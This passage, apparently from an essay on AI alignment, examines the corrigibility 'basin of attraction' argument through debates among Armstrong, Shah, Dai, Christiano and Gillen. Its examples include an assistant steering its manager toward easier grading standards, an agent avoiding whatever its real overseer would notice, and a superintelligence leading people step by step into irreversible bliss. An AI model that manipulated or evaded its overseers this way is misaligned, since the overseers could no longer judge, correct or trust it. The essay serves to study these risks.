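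If the billionaire instead wants to give his money to charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, the valet could steer him toward low administrative costs, animal welfare or causes close to home, and each would fit those ideas. The valet would be helping to form a judgment the billionaire doesn't have yet. Psychologists who study constructed preferences would expect such unsettled judgments to be common.

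Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden methods can't define corrigibility. Tricks and threats are easy to list, but the list is useless against an AI that can talk anyone into anything through pleasant conversation. One would have to judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with where they ideally should. That requires knowing what the person ought to value, and an AI that knew this could pursue those values directly.

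Rohin Shah replied in the comments that corrigibility is about motives as well as outcomes. If the valet steers the billionaire toward administrative costs because that makes charities easier for the valet to evaluate, the valet isn't corrigible. If the valet does it because the billionaire is frugal, that is fine, though it would be better to describe the options and ask the billionaire which way of being convinced he would endorse. The first valet does what the argument about overseer-shaping predicts, since it moves its judge toward a standard that is easier to satisfy. Shah's answer doesn't require knowing the billionaire's true values, but he admits that motives are hard to test.

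*The limits of corrigibility* still recommends weaker measures for AIs that serve as advisers along the way, such as making them indifferent to some kinds of influence, training them to give accurate answers, and using adversarial agents to reveal what they hide. Armstrong thinks these would, at best, turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk. That would be a large improvement, because a hundred nudges of 0.01 in the same direction would move the manager across the whole scale, while a hundred in random directions would typically move them by about 0.1.

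### Overseers who start out wrong

Dai has also argued that a perfectly steady overseer isn't enough. People may hold bad values that they took from an ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also misjudge unfamiliar dangers, such as messages that an AI has optimized to persuade them. The overseer and a corrigible AI then form a joint system whose values are a distorted version of what the overseer would really want. Corrigibility moves the AI toward the overseer's values but doesn't improve those values. In the first column of the table, the assistant ends up at exactly 1, but that doesn't show whether 1 is the right standard.

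Dai argues that we can conclude the result is good only if we assume a second basin around the overseer's true values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tried to learn those values directly and got them slightly wrong could also fall into it. Christiano's argument would then give no special reason to prefer corrigibility.

One reply is that errors in a corrigible AI at least don't pile up, because every new version refers back to the same people. Suppose that each of ten successors loses 5% of the standard it learns. The tenth keeps about 60% of the manager's standard if each learns from its predecessor, but 95% if each learns from the manager directly. This reply assumes that people's judgments stay fixed while the AI improves. The commenter who made it agreed that it would fail if successive versions nudged people along the way, but thought that the AI would have to contrive a lot for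 this to happen. An agent that gains from influence would need to contrive very little, as the example of one persuasive first report shows. The commenter's view is more plausible for a truly act-based agent, which would change people only by accident.

Other defenders expect the basin to be wide if people are careful. They think it is very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A system that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning, by its best current idea of a mistake, could remove them faster than it adds new ones. They argue that general principles of reasoning are harder to get badly wrong than particular values, so a system that starts near human standards of reasoning might correct the rest. Dai doubts that people will be careful enough, since very few researchers study how an AI should handle people's preferences about their own future values.

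Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't settle these problems, but considered them less urgent. He thought it plausible that changes in jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion had already altered people's values more than AI will, and in ways nobody endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a much larger effect than earlier technologies, because AIs will eventually mediate most conversations. He added that a user with only a vague idea of how they want to change leaves the choice to the AI's habits, and that small errors in how an AI changes its user could compound. This could happen because the user's wishes about how to change can change too.

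### A leader everyone trusts

A thought experiment from the same debate compares a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah, a wise and charismatic leader who listens to criticism, is open about his intentions and sincerely tries to help. His followers would call him corrigible, but they might still follow him into a mass suicide.

In the AI version, the system rescues a world on the edge of destroying itself, cures its diseases and lets people upload their minds. They ask it to make their virtual lives wonderful, and a few years later they have all chosen permanent bliss. The AI has told no lies, and people have welcomed every step. The last moral philosopher on Earth then asks about the suffering of wild animals. The AI agrees that the uploaded people would have wanted to help the animals if they had thought about it first. But they now want nobody to disturb them, and the AI acts on what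 they approve of.

The scenario's author believes that a long series of suggestions, each enthusiastically accepted, can lead people almost anywhere, and mostly to bad places. Christiano objected that one could tell the same story about people inventing new technologies without any AI. He also pointed out that an approval-directed agent picks actions that people approve of when they see them, rather than actions that will cause approval later. The author then withdrew the claim that such an AI would have a reason to turn people into yes-men, but still worried about where people would end up.

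That correction is important because, without an incentive to influence people, the agent has no reason to push them toward judgments that are easy to satisfy. The remaining danger is that their judgments drift. Drift is less alarming than steering as long as people can reverse it, but the uploaded people can't, because they have lost the wish to reconsider. Approving every step didn't protect them, since nobody asked them at any step whether they wanted to lose that wish.

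### When the visible problems run out

The objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* is mainly about testing and would apply even if overseers never changed. Its author, Jeremy Gillen, compares AI developers to engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineers quickly fix the leaks and the drag. But to know whether the ship will survive a storm at sea after ten years of rust, they need a theory of how the sea differs from the lake.

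Some flaws in an AI would appear only after it has run ten large research projects, improved its own design with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. For example, an agent might seek the approval of an overseer it imagines in great detail, including the overseer's blind spots. It could avoid everything the real overseer would notice and still do things the overseer would reject on reflection. Developers can train away the bad behavior they see, but this may hide the cause without removing it. Gillen expects developers to run out of visible problems well before they have fixed the important ones, and the feedback that drives correction would then stop.

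A commenter suggested a middle ground, in which the AI notices and reports new problems as they begin. People often lose their religion in stages, for instance. Gillen agreed that some changes are gradual enough to report, such as the AI's growing sense of how little its overseer knows. But he thinks many others happen at once, as when someone examines a habit and realizes they don't endorse it. Max Harms, whose design for corrigible agents had relied on the basin, has largely accepted the objection.

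An overseer who can change makes the testing problem worse than it is for Gillen's engineers, whose lake stays the same from one test to the next. This is because corrections start from disagreement between the overseer and the agent. In the steered example, that disagreement nearly vanished within three weeks while the manager's standard was falling.

### What each version of the argument needs

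In a modest version of the basin argument, a roughly corrigible agent keeps tracking its current overseer and lets that person stop or repair it. The overseer can change or be inattentive, as long as they still want to be able to step in. In all three columns of the table, the assistant ends up close to the manager. This property is useful because it lets people stop an agent when they can see its behavior and dislike it. But it doesn't protect against overseer-shaping, because an agent also tracks its overseer when the overseer's judgments have moved toward the agent's.

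An ambitious version holds that correction leads the agent to what its overseers wanted at the outset. This needs a fixed overseer, or one who strongly resists change. Suppose that while something steers the manager a tenth of the way toward 0 each week, the manager also recovers a fraction $r$ of the distance back to 1. The manager's view then settles at

$$h = \frac{r}{r + 0.1}.$$

Resistance as strong as the steering preserves half of the original standard, and resistance four times as strong preserves 80%. If the goal is what overseers would want after good reflection, even complete resistance isn't enough, for the reasons Dai gives. That version of the argument depends on the second basin, which nobody has shown to exist.

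Christiano's own version lies between these. It lets overseers change, provided they change only in ways they would want. It needs overseers who keep objecting to unwanted influence, an agent that can recognize such influence in its own plans, and some way to notice the influence the agent misses. The manager's memory isn't enough to catch what the agent misses. The company could keep old reports and have the manager regrade one without knowing its first grade, or have somebody who has never read the assistant's work grade one. If the manager regraded a report every five weeks and returned to the original standard each time, the standard in the steered example would never fall below 0.59. With a check every two weeks, it would never fall below 0.81.

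Returning automatically to the old standard would also undo what the manager had rightly learned, such as that a favorite journal fakes its peer reviews. So the check can only prompt the manager to ask why the standard moved. If the assistant helps answer that, it gets another chance to influence the manager.
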